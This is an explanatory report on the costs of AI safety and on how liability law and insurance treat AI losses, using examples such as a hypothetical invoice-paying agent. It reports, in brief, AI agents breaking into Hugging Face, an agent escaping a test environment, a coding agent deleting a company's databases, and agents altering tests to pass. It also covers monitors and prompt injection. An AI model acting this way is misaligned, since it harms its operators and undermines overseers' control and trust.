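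American law is another obstacle. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would award them without it. The US Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. If the accident did $5 million of harm, a $9 billion award would be 1,800 times the compensation. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the court ruled that a jury may not punish a company for harm to people outside the case, and Weil's damages are for harm the system might have done to other people but didn't. A legislature could avoid part of this problem by charging developers a fee for the risk, but it would need the same estimate.

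Developers would also have a strong reason to hide near misses, or to settle quietly with anyone who noticed one. The rule would work only alongside compulsory incident reporting, with penalties for not reporting that are on the scale of a $9 billion award. Weil's approach also depends on a smaller accident happening first and someone suing over it, so it does least to address a system that behaves well until it fails catastrophically.

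## Safety as a running cost, compared with computer security

The threat of lawsuits gives an AI developer a reason to spend money on safety before anything goes wrong. Companies have long paid for computer security for similar reasons, and economists have estimated how much of it is worth buying. Whether their answer applies to AI depends on what developers pay for and how those costs change.

### What developers spend

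The clearest figure for the running cost of safety is for research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that about 6% of the computing power the company used for AI research went to safety in a sample week, 13 to 20 July 2026. Safety here means alignment (getting models to behave as intended), interpretability (working out what happens inside them) and evaluation, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). Safety's share was 12% for research that AI itself carried out, as Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Both figures are Anthropic's own, and they are conservative because the company counted work as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally.

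The 6% can be used to estimate a rough upper limit on safety research spending. *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026) puts Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs at $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026. If all of that had paid for research, and the July week was typical, safety research would have cost about $540 million over those six months. The real figure is lower because much of the computing power served customers.

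Other costs grow with use. Developers screen requests and answers with classifiers, AI models that look for things like instructions for making weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper by Anthropic researchers, estimates that this screening would add 23.7% to computing, based on how much text each classifier would read and write in 1,000 random exchanges from the company's Claude.ai service. In January 2026 Anthropic said that a redesigned version added only about 1%, partly because a first check that uses little computing now passes only suspicious exchanges to one that uses more.

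OpenAI has added a system that monitors its models for misbehaviour. OpenAI estimates that the system adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitors, although this varies a lot with the task. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* explains that detectors that need little computing examine a model's internal activity, and AI agents investigate anything suspicious. The 20% isn't a share of OpenAI's whole budget, and it isn't comparable with Anthropic's 1% because the two systems do different jobs.

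Staff costs are harder to estimate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the working weeks the company's researchers recorded on safety and alignment rose by 77% from January to September, partly through new hires and partly through people moving from other work. This growth rate alone isn't enough to calculate what those staff cost.

Outside testing looks cheap by comparison. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. At an assumed $500,000 per person per year, including overheads, that team would cost about $1 million, plus computing. Access may be harder to get than money. According to thezvi, the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,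 promised in September.

### Pauses and lost customers

The largest safety costs may never appear in a budget. In August 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models it meant to release. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes the company as saying it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". Its largest planned training run was still on hold at the time. In September, after another agent escaped a secure test environment, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and held back a new one, GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*.

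Anthropic suspended some cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training after its own incidents. Separately, it delayed the initial training of a new model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft.

Delaying a model could be expensive. Anthropic tells investors that new models drive customers' usage, and therefore its revenue. Its revenue grew 45% in the third quarter to $16.8 billion, according to thezvi, or about 13% a month. If a delay pushed all of that growth back by a month, a quarter like that one would bring in about $2 billion less. This is closer to a ceiling than an estimate, because delaying one model wouldn't hold back all of the growth, but it is nearly four times the upper limit for six months of safety research. A pause can also leave expensive computers idle, because Anthropic has to pay for much of its capacity whether or not it uses it.

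Even talk of slowing AI development can frighten investors. After Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slower pace on 12 September, companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost more than $600 billion in market value in two days. Traders worried that AI developers would buy fewer chips. Hindustan Times reports that shares recovered, partly because Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI said their companies wouldn't cut investment.

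Safeguards can also drive customers away. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that it would keep prompts and answers from its most capable models, Mythos and Fable, for 30 days. It argued that the most sophisticated misuse spreads across many sessions and accounts, so a system that checks each exchange and then deletes it will miss the pattern. According to Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, Anthropic predicted that the rule would "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". Many regulated companies accepted the argument but still couldn't use the models. Sharing sensitive data with another vendor meant notifying their own customers and reworking contracts, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026). Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data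 retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* reports that OpenAI announced its own zero-retention option in August.

Anthropic's solution, which it began to release in November, leaves the logs in the customer's own cloud account. Anthropic's software scans them for signs of misuse and alerts the customer, but its staff can't read them. This probably wins back some buyers, but they now have to employ people to deal with the alerts. It is unclear how much revenue the original rule cost. thezvi lists data retention among the reasons for Anthropic's difficult third quarter, alongside unpopular models and strong competition.

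Refusing harmless requests also costs money. The 2025 classifiers raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. If the invoice agent refused that share of its work, people would have to handle 760 more invoices a year, adding about $4,200 in costs. That amount is small, but customers notice refusals. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 with lower costs* reports that Anthropic designed Fable 5.1, released in September, partly to reduce false alarms from its safeguards.

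Stricter enforcement would cost more. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules. On revenue of about $33 billion, that is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Some of these customers broke commercial terms rather than safety rules, so only part of the lost revenue would be a cost of safety.

### How much protection is worth buying

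Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a company should spend to protect its information. They assumed that each extra dollar of security reduces the risk by less than the one before. The company wants the lowest total of two costs:

total cost = security spending + expected loss that remains

In a simple version of the model, every additional h dollars of spending halves the remaining loss. If E is the expected loss with no protection and z is the spending, then:

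total cost = z + E × (½)^(z/h)

The company should stop when another dollar of spending would prevent less than a dollar of loss. With k = h ÷ 0.693, this happens at:

best spending = k × ln(E ÷ k)

If k is larger than E, the company should spend nothing. The best amount to spend is at most 1 ÷ 2.718, or about 37%, of E, and it reaches that limit when k equals E ÷ 2.718. Gordon and Loeb proved that this limit holds for two broad families of formulas for how spending reduces risk.

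The invoice company has an expected loss of $200,000 a year, so it should spend at most about $74,000 on prevention. The table shows how the best amount depends on how well the controls work.

| Cost of halving the remaining loss | Best yearly spending | Expected loss left |
|---|---|---|
| $7,000 | $30,000 | $10,000 |
| $51,000 | $74,000 | $74,000 |
| $100,000 | $47,000 | $144,000 |
| $150,000 | $0 | $200,000 |

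The 37% is a ceiling rather than a target, because the company needs few controls if they work very well and shouldn't buy many if they work badly. Monitoring like OpenAI's would fit under that ceiling. Even if the agent's whole price of 50 cents an invoice went to computing, a 20% surcharge would come to only $20,000 a year.

The ceiling is only as reliable as the estimate of the expected loss. If the $10 million failure has a 5% yearly chance instead of 1%, the expected loss is $600,000 and the ceiling is about $221,000. The model also assumes that the company cares only about average losses, so it is a poor guide to losses that could bankrupt the company, and Gordon and Loeb set catastrophic losses aside. The ceiling can also be higher than 37%. In *On the Gordon & Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson (2006) constructed a case that met their general assumptions but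 justified spending up to 50%.

E includes only what the company would lose, so the model omits harm to outsiders. Suppose the invoice agent also exposes suppliers to $300,000 a year of expected losses that they can't recover. If everyone's losses counted, the ceiling would be about 37% of $500,000, or $184,000, but the company still has no financial reason to spend more than $74,000. Gordon, Loeb and two colleagues extended the model in 2015 to include outsiders' losses.

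### Whether security spending reduces insured losses

Insurance claims offer some evidence that security controls work. The UK government says that organisations with the controls in its Cyber Essentials scheme, such as firewalls and prompt software updates, make 92% fewer cyber insurance claims. *Using Data to Prioritize Cybersecurity Investments* (2023), by the insurance broker Marsh McLennan, compared companies' answers to security questionnaires with their claims. Companies that had hardened their systems, for example by switching off features they didn't need, were about a fifth as likely to have an incident as those that hadn't. Companies with such controls probably differ from those without them in other ways too, so the controls may prevent fewer incidents than these figures suggest.

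Insurers' results are harder to interpret. A loss ratio is the share of premiums that an insurer pays out in claims. Among the largest US cyber insurers in 2021, it ranged from under 40% to over 100%, according to the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which represents state regulators. An insurer with a low ratio may have picked safer customers or helped them improve their security, but it may also have charged more or been lucky. The average fell from about two-thirds in 2020 and 2021 to under half in 2022, after insurers had started to require controls such as a second login step and had also raised prices steeply. If premiums rise by 50% and claims stay the same, a ratio of 66% drops to 44% without any improvement in security.

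Cyber insurers usually give only modest discounts for good security. *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies* (Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, 2019) examined policies that insurers had filed with US state regulators. Insurers typically based the price on the customer's revenue or assets, and some then adjusted it for security. State rules commonly limit discretionary discounts to around 25%. On a premium of $50,000, that is at most $12,500 a year, which wouldn't pay for one security specialist.

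Some scholars doubt that insurers do much to improve security. Abraham and Schwarcz (2022), in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance*, argue that insurers often lack the information or the incentive to reduce their customers' risks. An insurer that pays for research on prevention can't easily stop competitors from using the results, and one that demands expensive controls may lose customers to a less demanding rival. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) point out in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* that lawyers often direct the investigation after an attack to keep its findings confidential, so the insurer may never learn which control failed.

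There is better evidence that computer security controls work than that insurance makes companies adopt them. AI insurers don't yet have a comparable record of claims to show even that AI safety controls work.

### Where AI safety resembles security

Such a record might not stay useful for long. Trout and colleagues note that the length of tasks agents can complete unaided is doubling roughly every four months, and that new uses and weaknesses appear about as fast. Attackers make old security data unreliable in much the same way. A test also can't prove that a computer network or an AI model has no dangerous flaw, only that the testers didn't find one.

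AI safeguards, like computer security controls, need constant upkeep. Anthropic ran 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months with its bioweapon filters off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Controls that exist but aren't switched on are a familiar problem in computer security too.

Safeguards create a steady stream of alerts even when they work. In August 2026, Anthropic's monitoring screened more than a billion decisions by its own research agents and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 that month. A second system, which reviews records afterwards, flags one or two cases in every thousand. Someone has to check which of these were false alarms and whether the systems missed anything worse.

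### Where it differs

A flaw that a model picks up in training is in every copy, like a flaw in a popular operating system. Trout and colleagues report that three providers account for over 80% of deployments.

The bigger difference is that engineers can often close a security hole by changing a few lines of code, but there may be no such lines behind a model's bad behaviour. The developer can add a filter quickly, but a lasting fix may require more training, which can change how the model behaves elsewhere. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that it might have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense". Customers would also have expenses, which would total $25 million if 1,000 of them each repeated a $25,000 trial like the invoice company's before using the replacement model.

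Computer security is mostly about attackers, who tend to choose easy targets. A company with better defences than others may therefore escape attack even if its defences are imperfect. Being better defended than other companies doesn't protect it from accidents, such as an AI agent paying every supplier twice.

Unauthorised actions by an AI system are hard to classify as either a safety or a security problem, because a control can fail as it would in an attack, but without an attacker. Xataka gives the example of a coding agent that has to make a program pass its tests and does so by changing the tests.

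Progress in AI can also make the losses bigger. A more capable agent can do more damage when it fails, and its owner will probably trust it with more. Suppose a new version of the invoice agent has a 0.5% yearly chance of severe failure instead of 1%. The company responds by letting it make larger payments, so a severe failure would now cost $30 million. The expected loss from severe failures rises from $100,000 to $150,000, even though the agent is more reliable. Gordon and Loeb's model doesn't capture this because it holds the size of the loss fixed. Trout and colleagues argue that agents' capabilities are improving faster than their reliability. If so, developers may have to spend more each year just to stop expected losses from growing.

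### Which costs behave like security costs

| Safety cost | What makes it grow | Closest comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Filters and monitoring | Use of the model | Security software |
| Staff who check alerts | Number of alerts | Security staff |
| Outside testing | New versions and uses | Hiring hackers to test a network |
| Safety research | The developer's ambitions | Designing a safer product |
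| Retraining | Serious flaws found after release | Product recall |
| Pauses and delays | Revenue growth and rivals' speed | Factory shutdown |
| Customers lost to safeguards | What rivals allow | Product feature that buyers dislike |

Filters, monitoring, alert checks and outside testing are like security costs in that they recur, and a developer can estimate them in advance and include them in the price of each use. Gordon and Loeb's reasoning applies to them fairly well, as long as someone has a usable estimate of the expected loss.

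Safety research is closer to a one-time design cost, like that of designing a kettle that doesn't overheat. Every copy benefits, so a developer with ten times the sales pays a tenth as much per sale for the same research, which favours large developers. Retraining also benefits every copy, but it is hard to plan for because the developer doesn't know when a serious flaw will turn up.

Of the costs of safety, pauses and lost customers are the least like security costs, because they depend on what competitors do. A developer that pauses may lose customers to rivals that carry on. If they all pause together, they still lose time but don't lose customers to one another. This is roughly why Amodei has called for the industry to coordinate its pace. thezvi concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic won't slow down on its own.

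## Which AI losses existing insurance covers

Even a company that spends the right amount on prevention will have some losses, and its existing insurance may pay for part of them. Most companies bought that insurance without AI agents in mind, so they have to read each policy to find out what it covers.

### Silent cover and its precedent

Many policies neither mention AI nor exclude it. The coverage they provide for AI losses is called silent cover, and its scope becomes clear only after a claim. It exists because insurers write policies broadly; a general liability policy, for example, covers accidents without listing every possible cause. An article on healthcare in the National Law Review argues that when an AI transcription error leads to a wrong dose, the patient has an ordinary malpractice claim, which the insurer should pay unless the policy excludes AI. The insurance broker Aon estimates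 that silent cover accounts for more than 90% of insured AI risk, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*.

Cyberattacks were once in the same position. In 2017 a malicious program called NotPetya spread through companies around the world, and some of them claimed on property policies that didn't mention cyberattacks. The drug company Merck claimed $1.4 billion and settled with the last of its insurers only in 2024. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Lloyd's of London responded by requiring property policies to state, by 2020, whether they covered or excluded cyber losses. Insurers now sell separate cyber policies and exclude cyber losses from many others.

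AI is harder to separate out because, as Leung and colleagues point out, it can be the cause of a loss, the tool someone used to cause it, the product that failed, or just part of the background.

Silent cover still has some value, because US courts generally interpret ambiguous wording against the insurer that wrote it. But a company may have to sue to collect. It could also lose the whole policy if its application described its use of AI inaccurately.

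### Checking the policies one by one

A company should first list where it uses AI, including AI inside its vendors' products. For each policy, it then needs to know what triggers payment, what the definitions and exclusions rule out, and whether a lower limit applies to AI losses. The law firm Fenwick warns in *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* that insurers may narrow cover by changing a definition, so looking for a page headed "AI exclusion" isn't enough.

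Coverage also depends on who suffers the loss. Liability insurance pays what a company owes to other people, while first-party insurance pays for the company's own losses. The invoice company's $10 million failure would mostly be its own loss, so much of its insurance wouldn't apply.

**General liability** insurance pays when someone claims that the company injured them, damaged their property, or harmed them in certain other ways, such as defamation. An insurer may dispute whether harm from an AI system was an accident, or whether a chatbot's text counts as advertising. Standard US policies don't count electronic data as tangible property, so deleting a customer's files usually isn't property damage.

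**Professional liability** insurance, also called errors and omissions (E&O), pays when a client claims that the insured company did its work badly. If a doctor reads a false AI-generated note and misses the error, the doctor's policy should cover the claim. Coverage is less clear if the note goes straight into a prescription without anyone reading it. Another article in the National Law Review warns that insurers may argue that relying on AI output isn't a professional service.

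**Cyber insurance** pays for a company's own costs and claims against it, usually after a data breach or an intrusion. It may also cover "system failure", meaning an outage without an attack. Fenwick considers cyber policies the most stable source of cover for AI losses, and some insurers have confirmed in writing that their policies cover AI-enabled attacks. But cyber insurance may not cover losses from an AI system's wrong answer or mistaken payment, because these involve no intruder.

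**Directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance** pays when someone accuses a company's leaders of a wrongful act, such as ignoring a known danger or exaggerating what their AI can do. It doesn't cover the operating loss that led to the accusation, and it generally excludes deliberate dishonesty.

Some AI losses fall under other policies. A rejected job applicant's claim over a hiring algorithm would normally fall under the employer's employment practices cover. A suit by the company's shareholders over the same algorithm would fall under directors and officers (D&O) insurance. Fenwick points out that cover therefore depends on how claimants present their case as well as on what the AI did.

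The table applies this to four ways the invoice agent could lose $10 million.

| What happens | Policy to try first | Likely obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The agent pays every supplier twice | Cyber, if it covers system failure | The policy may pay for repairs and lost income but not the money itself |
| An employee makes the agent pay a shell company | Crime | The limit may be far below $10 million |
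| A forged email makes the agent pay a criminal | Crime, or fraud cover in a cyber policy | The wording may require the criminal to deceive a person |
| The agent skips an approval step to clear a backlog | None obvious | There is no attacker and no outside claimant |

### The exclusions of 2026

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes standard policy language that many US insurers use. In January 2026 it introduced three optional AI exclusions for general liability insurance. The insurer W. R. Berkley has written a much broader AI exclusion for other policies.

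| Exclusion | Where it applies | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Injury, property damage, and defamation and similar claims arising out of generative AI |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Only defamation and similar claims arising out of generative AI |
| CG 35 08 | Cover for products and completed work | Injury and property damage arising out of generative AI |
| Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | D&O, E&O and fiduciary liability | Any claim arising out of the use, deployment or development of AI |

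A company whose policy includes CG 40 48 would still be covered if its AI system injured someone, but not for a claim like Wolf River's defamation suit against Google. With CG 40 47, it wouldn't be covered for either.

It isn't clear whether "generative AI" includes an agent that pays invoices. *The coverage gap*, from the newsletter aicentral, reads the ISO definition as broad enough to include automated decision-making tools. But Verisk is considering separate exclusions for agents, which suggests the existing ones may not clearly cover everything an agent does.

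Berkley's exclusion is clearer. It applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI "by any person or entity", so a company might lose its cover merely because a claimant alleges that a supplier used AI. Hamilton Select excludes professional claims only if they involve generative AI used by the policyholder.

An exclusion affects a company only once it is in that company's policy. In the United States, an insurer commonly files the wording with state regulators first, then decides whether to add it to policies, often at renewal. Reports that insurers are retreating from AI mostly count these filings. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. It also cites a report from April that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests.

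Neither figure shows how many policies contain an exclusion. AIG told the Illinois regulator that it had "no plans to implement" its exclusion. Its spokesman later said that AIG adopts ISO's standard forms automatically, and Chubb also has the option to use them. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) quotes a lawyer who expects the filings to lead to adoption soon. In September, *Most carriers are silent on AI* (Rosanes, 2026) still reported that most insurers had taken no explicit position. By November, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) was reporting that exclusions were spreading through general liability and E&O policies.

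### The argument over excluding AI

The main argument for exclusions is that insurers haven't charged for AI risk. CSIS quotes the reinsurance broker Lockton Re, which found in February 2026 that general liability insurers "do not currently model, underwrite, or price AI risks". An exclusion lets such an insurer keep selling the rest of the policy. Otherwise it must either cover AI losses of unknown cost without charging for them or turn down customers who use AI, who would soon be most of its customers.

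Insurers also know little about what their customers do with AI. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 market participants in 2025 and concluded that most of their answers reflected opinions rather than data. According to Testudo, which sells AI insurance, the cumulative number of US lawsuits involving generative AI grew by 978% from 2021 to 2025. That growth started from a small base, but it helps explain why insurers are nervous.

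In October 2026 Nick Studer, who runs Marsh's insurance brokerage business, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step". He argued that exclusions would make cover less certain and lead to more disputes. According to Hindustan Times, the letter said that Marsh would advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer imposed them. Marsh is the world's largest insurance broker, so insurers that exclude AI could lose a lot of business.

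Studer later said that often AI just changes a risk that insurers already cover, and nobody can separate its contribution from the other causes (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). He said other AI risks expose gaps in existing products, and insurers could adapt those products. He wasn't sure whether any risk was unique to AI.

Marsh works for insurance buyers, so it has a commercial interest in broad cover, but its argument is convincing for ordinary losses. If an accountant uses AI to draft a report and misses a mistake, the insurer has already charged for the risk of bad accounting. The argument is weaker for an agent that moves money without approval, because insurers didn't allow for that risk when they set past premiums. Marsh conceded in its letter that agents and autonomous decisions might create "genuinely novel exposures".

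Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, says there have been very few AI claims so far. This suggests that AI is not yet ruining insurers, but it also leaves insurers with little data for setting a price. A narrow exclusion for unsupervised actions by AI, with the option to buy that cover back, would be easier to defend than one that applies whenever AI is involved. Insurers may eventually narrow their exclusions in this way. Bloomberg Government's *Policyholders Should Negotiate to Limit AI Exclusions at Renewal* notes that they also started with broad exclusions for Covid-19 and cryptocurrency.

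### PocketOS: a deletion without an attacker

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production databases of PocketOS, a software company, in nine seconds. It used a valid access token with too many permissions. The company also lost its backups, and the most recent surviving copy was three months old, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026).

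PocketOS both operated the agent and suffered the loss. A company in this position would turn first to its cyber policy to cover its own losses. The insurer could reply that nobody broke in, because the agent had valid credentials. The company could argue that it never authorised the deletion, and this argument is stronger if the policy's definition of unauthorised access includes exceeding one's permissions.

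System failure cover would be a better basis for a claim, since it doesn't require an attacker. It might pay to restore the data and replace lost income. But the insurer could argue that the system carried out a valid command correctly and so didn't fail.

Customers who lost data or couldn't use the software could claim that the company had failed to provide its service, which is the kind of claim E&O insurance is meant to cover. The wrongful act might be giving the agent such a powerful token, or keeping backups where the agent could delete them. Berkley's exclusion would probably bar coverage, even though the policy would cover the same careless handling of permissions if a human employee had deleted the data.

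General liability insurance wouldn't help much, because it doesn't cover the company's own losses and usually doesn't cover deleted data. Directors and officers (D&O) insurance would matter only if someone sued the directors. The coding agent's developer probably has errors and omissions (E&O) insurance too, but the developer's contract may cap what it owes.

An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine uses the case to argue that existing policies become less likely to pay as AI moves from writing text to making changes itself. A company that gives an agent more autonomy may therefore lose some cover even if its policy stays the same.

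### Hugging Face: an attack by another company's agents

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems without permission. Any resulting losses are easier for the victim to insure than for the operator, because a typical cyber policy covers unauthorised access whether a person or a program is responsible. Stewarts think such a policy could pay for the response, data restoration, lost income and possibly claims from customers. Many cyber policies exclude state-sponsored attacks, but few have an AI exclusion that would apply here. The victim's insurer could then try to recover its payout from the operator.

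The operator would have more difficulty claiming on its own policies. Its cyber insurance doesn't automatically cover attacks that its agents launch against others. Its E&O insurance would require a wrongful act, such as failing to contain the agents properly. General liability insurance could apply because the victim isn't a customer, but that would depend on the legal basis of the claim, and lost data again may not be covered.

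Many policies also exclude intentional harm. The agents' actions looked deliberate, but the operator had neither ordered nor expected them. Stewarts argue that insurers shouldn't treat these actions as the company's intentional wrongdoing, because intent is a state of a human mind. Even if courts accept this, they will probably look closely at how people instructed and supervised the agents.

Directors and officers (D&O) insurance could cover claims by shareholders that the operator's leaders ignored or hid the danger. David Sacks, an investor on a White House AI task force, has suggested that insurers could sometimes refuse such a claim if staff had reported the safety problem internally under the industry's voluntary agreement. That would punish leaders who ignored the report, but it might also discourage staff from writing one.

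How a policy counts events can matter as much as what it covers. Suppose AI agents make 60 intrusions, each causing a loss of $100,000. The policy pays up to $5 million per event after a $100,000 deductible (the part the customer bears). If the intrusions count as one event, the loss is $6 million and the insurer pays $5 million. If they count as 60 events, each loss equals the deductible and the insurer pays nothing.

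### Policies that name AI

Under affirmative cover, the insurer explicitly agrees to pay for AI losses. The market for it is still small, and CSIS puts the highest limits at $25 million to $50 million per customer.

Munich Re has sold aiSure since 2018, with limits of up to $50 million. It backs a vendor's promise about how well a model will perform. For example, the invoice vendor might guarantee no more than one error per 10,000 invoices. If the agent made three errors in 10,000, the vendor would owe its customer compensation and Munich Re would cover the vendor. The guarantee could be worth far more to the customer than the vendor's $100,000 liability cap. Munich Re limits each guarantee, charges by volume and requires regular reports.

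Armilla and AIUC sell liability insurance that covers failures by AI agents. Armilla started selling it in April 2025 with backing from Lloyd's insurers and raised its limit to $25 million in January 2026. AIUC offers up to $50 million, tied to its AIUC-1 audit. Testudo, which also has backing from Lloyd's, began selling AI liability cover to mid-sized companies in January 2026.

Cowbell's policy for small and medium-sized US businesses, due on 1 January 2027, may be the closest match for the invoice company. It pays only if a defined "AI Incident" occurs, such as an unauthorised action by an agent. According to the National Law Review, the policy may cover misdirected transactions, runaway usage charges and claims by outsiders. Those terms address the failure in the fourth row of the earlier table, but a buyer would still need to check the limit for misdirected payments.

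Other insurers add AI cover to existing policies. CFC added explicit AI cover to seven product lines in June 2026, and Beazley asks customers how they govern AI before it offers cover. Coalition's deepfake endorsement covers the cost of responding to a fake video or voice, but it doesn't settle who bears the loss if an employee transfers money because of the fake.

A policy may pay less for an AI loss than the limit on its first page. Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) reports that insurers have started to add sublimits (lower limits for one kind of loss) for AI to cyber, professional and D&O policies. Infosecurity Magazine gives the example of a $5 million programme that pays only $500,000 for an AI claim, which is 5% of the loss in the invoice company's severe failure. Some policies also exclude a single AI failure that affects many customers at once.

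### Comparing 55 threats with 26 products

Leung and colleagues tried to map the whole market. They listed 55 AI threats and 26 insurance products and exclusions, and three people independently coded each of the 1,430 combinations.

| Position | Combinations | Share of those with a position |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | 243 | 52.7% |
| Silent or unclear | 127 | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 19.7% |
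| No public position | 969 | |

Leung and colleagues treat the 52.7% as an upper bound because the coders relied mostly on public materials rather than actual policies. If a product page said that the insurance covered hallucinations, for example, they coded it as affirmative. The figure also doesn't measure the share of AI losses that insurers would pay for, because each combination counts once, however common or costly the threat is.

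Among the risks from agents, they coded standard cyber insurance as affirmatively covering "tool misuse". That category seems to fit what happened at PocketOS, but Infosecurity Magazine doubts that a cyber policy would pay. For "rogue agents", they found affirmative cover from Armilla, AIUC, Testudo and two other sellers, but no public position in standard cyber insurance.

Hidden instructions could make an AI agent leak private data if it can see that data, read untrusted content and communicate with the outside world. Leung and colleagues found neither explicit cover nor an exclusion for this combination of permissions, and they recommend removing at least one of the three before relying on insurance. The invoice agent probably has all three, since it handles bank details and reads and answers suppliers' emails.

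In a companion study, the same group compared the map with 3,054 public AI incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven products cover model drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change, but none of the incidents involved it. Deepfake fraud was the most frequent recent threat, but only three products cover it. Drift may go unreported, because companies rarely announce that a model has become slightly worse. Even so, the number of products covering a threat is a poor guide to how often it causes harm.

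### How much cover companies say they want

In February 2025 the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, surveyed 600 people with influence over their companies' insurance, 100 each in China, France, Germany, Japan, the UK and the US (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025, *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*). All of their companies already used generative AI and had bought or renewed insurance within the previous three years.

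More than 90% of surveyed companies wanted insurance for AI risks, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it. Among companies with fewer than 50 employees, less than 40% said they would pay that much. Interest was higher among companies that used AI heavily or had already had a serious failure, which suggests that insurers could face adverse selection.

More than 60% of the medium-sized and large companies surveyed believed that their existing insurance covered generative AI. Some may be right, but they cannot be sure under silent cover, where the policy neither expressly includes nor excludes AI losses.

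The survey recorded stated intentions rather than purchases, and it left out companies that don't use AI. The extra 10% may also not buy much cover. On an assumed premium of $50,000, it comes to $5,000 a year, which would buy $100,000 to $500,000 of AI cover at the Mexican seller Harbor's rates of 1% to 5% of the amount covered.

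## Calculating a premium for an AI agent

An insurer that explicitly covers AI losses can build the premium from the expected loss, the cost of the capital behind the policy, and its own expenses and profit. The hard part is finding numbers for this calculation, because there are almost no past claims to go by.

### The formula

Trout and colleagues give a schematic formula:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

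Multiplying severity, probability and exposure gives the expected loss for the year. The other three terms are multipliers that raise or lower the price. The system factor reflects how the customer built and protected the agent. The sector factor is higher where mistakes are more expensive, so an agent in financial services costs more to insure than the same agent managing a shop's stock. The accumulation factor raises the price to cover the risk that one cause produces losses for many customers at once. The formula then divides by the fraction of the premium left after the insurer's share, so an insurer that needs $80 to cover losses and wants to keep 20% of the premium has to charge $100.

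An insurer that combines many factors in a premium can easily count the same thing twice. Suppose it measures the agent's failure rate with a duplicate-payment check switched on. That rate already reflects the check, so a further discount for having one would make the premium too low.

### Where the numbers come from

Insurers mostly have to estimate severity from their own records, because public databases of AI incidents rarely include dollar costs. They can also use data on incidents that didn't involve AI, since a duplicate payment, for example, costs a company the same whether a clerk or an agent made it.

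For the largest losses, Trout and colleagues suggest red teaming, in which testers attack the system to see how much damage they can make it do. If testers can't make the invoice agent pay out more than $3 million, a cleverer criminal still might, so the paper's claim that red teaming sets an upper bound on severity is too strong. A bank limit that blocks payments beyond a total of $3 million would be a much better reason to use that figure in the formula.

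To estimate probability, they suggest performance evaluations, which run the customer's actual system on realistic tasks and count the failures. Two systems built on the same model can fail at very different rates, which an industry average would hide. Averages also go out of date quickly. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company estimates that AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while usage grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the two years. An insurer using the 2023 rate in 2025 would have overestimated the frequency about fivefold. The data is noisy, as the paper acknowledges, and doesn't show whether the incidents became more expensive.

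Insurers have managed with little data before. In the early decades of nuclear power, they estimated about one serious incident per 400 years of operating a reactor, while a US government report estimated one per 20,000 years. A later study found the insurers' figure was the right order of magnitude. But reactors changed slowly and insurers had years to correct a bad estimate, whereas a customer can replace the model behind an AI agent in an afternoon.

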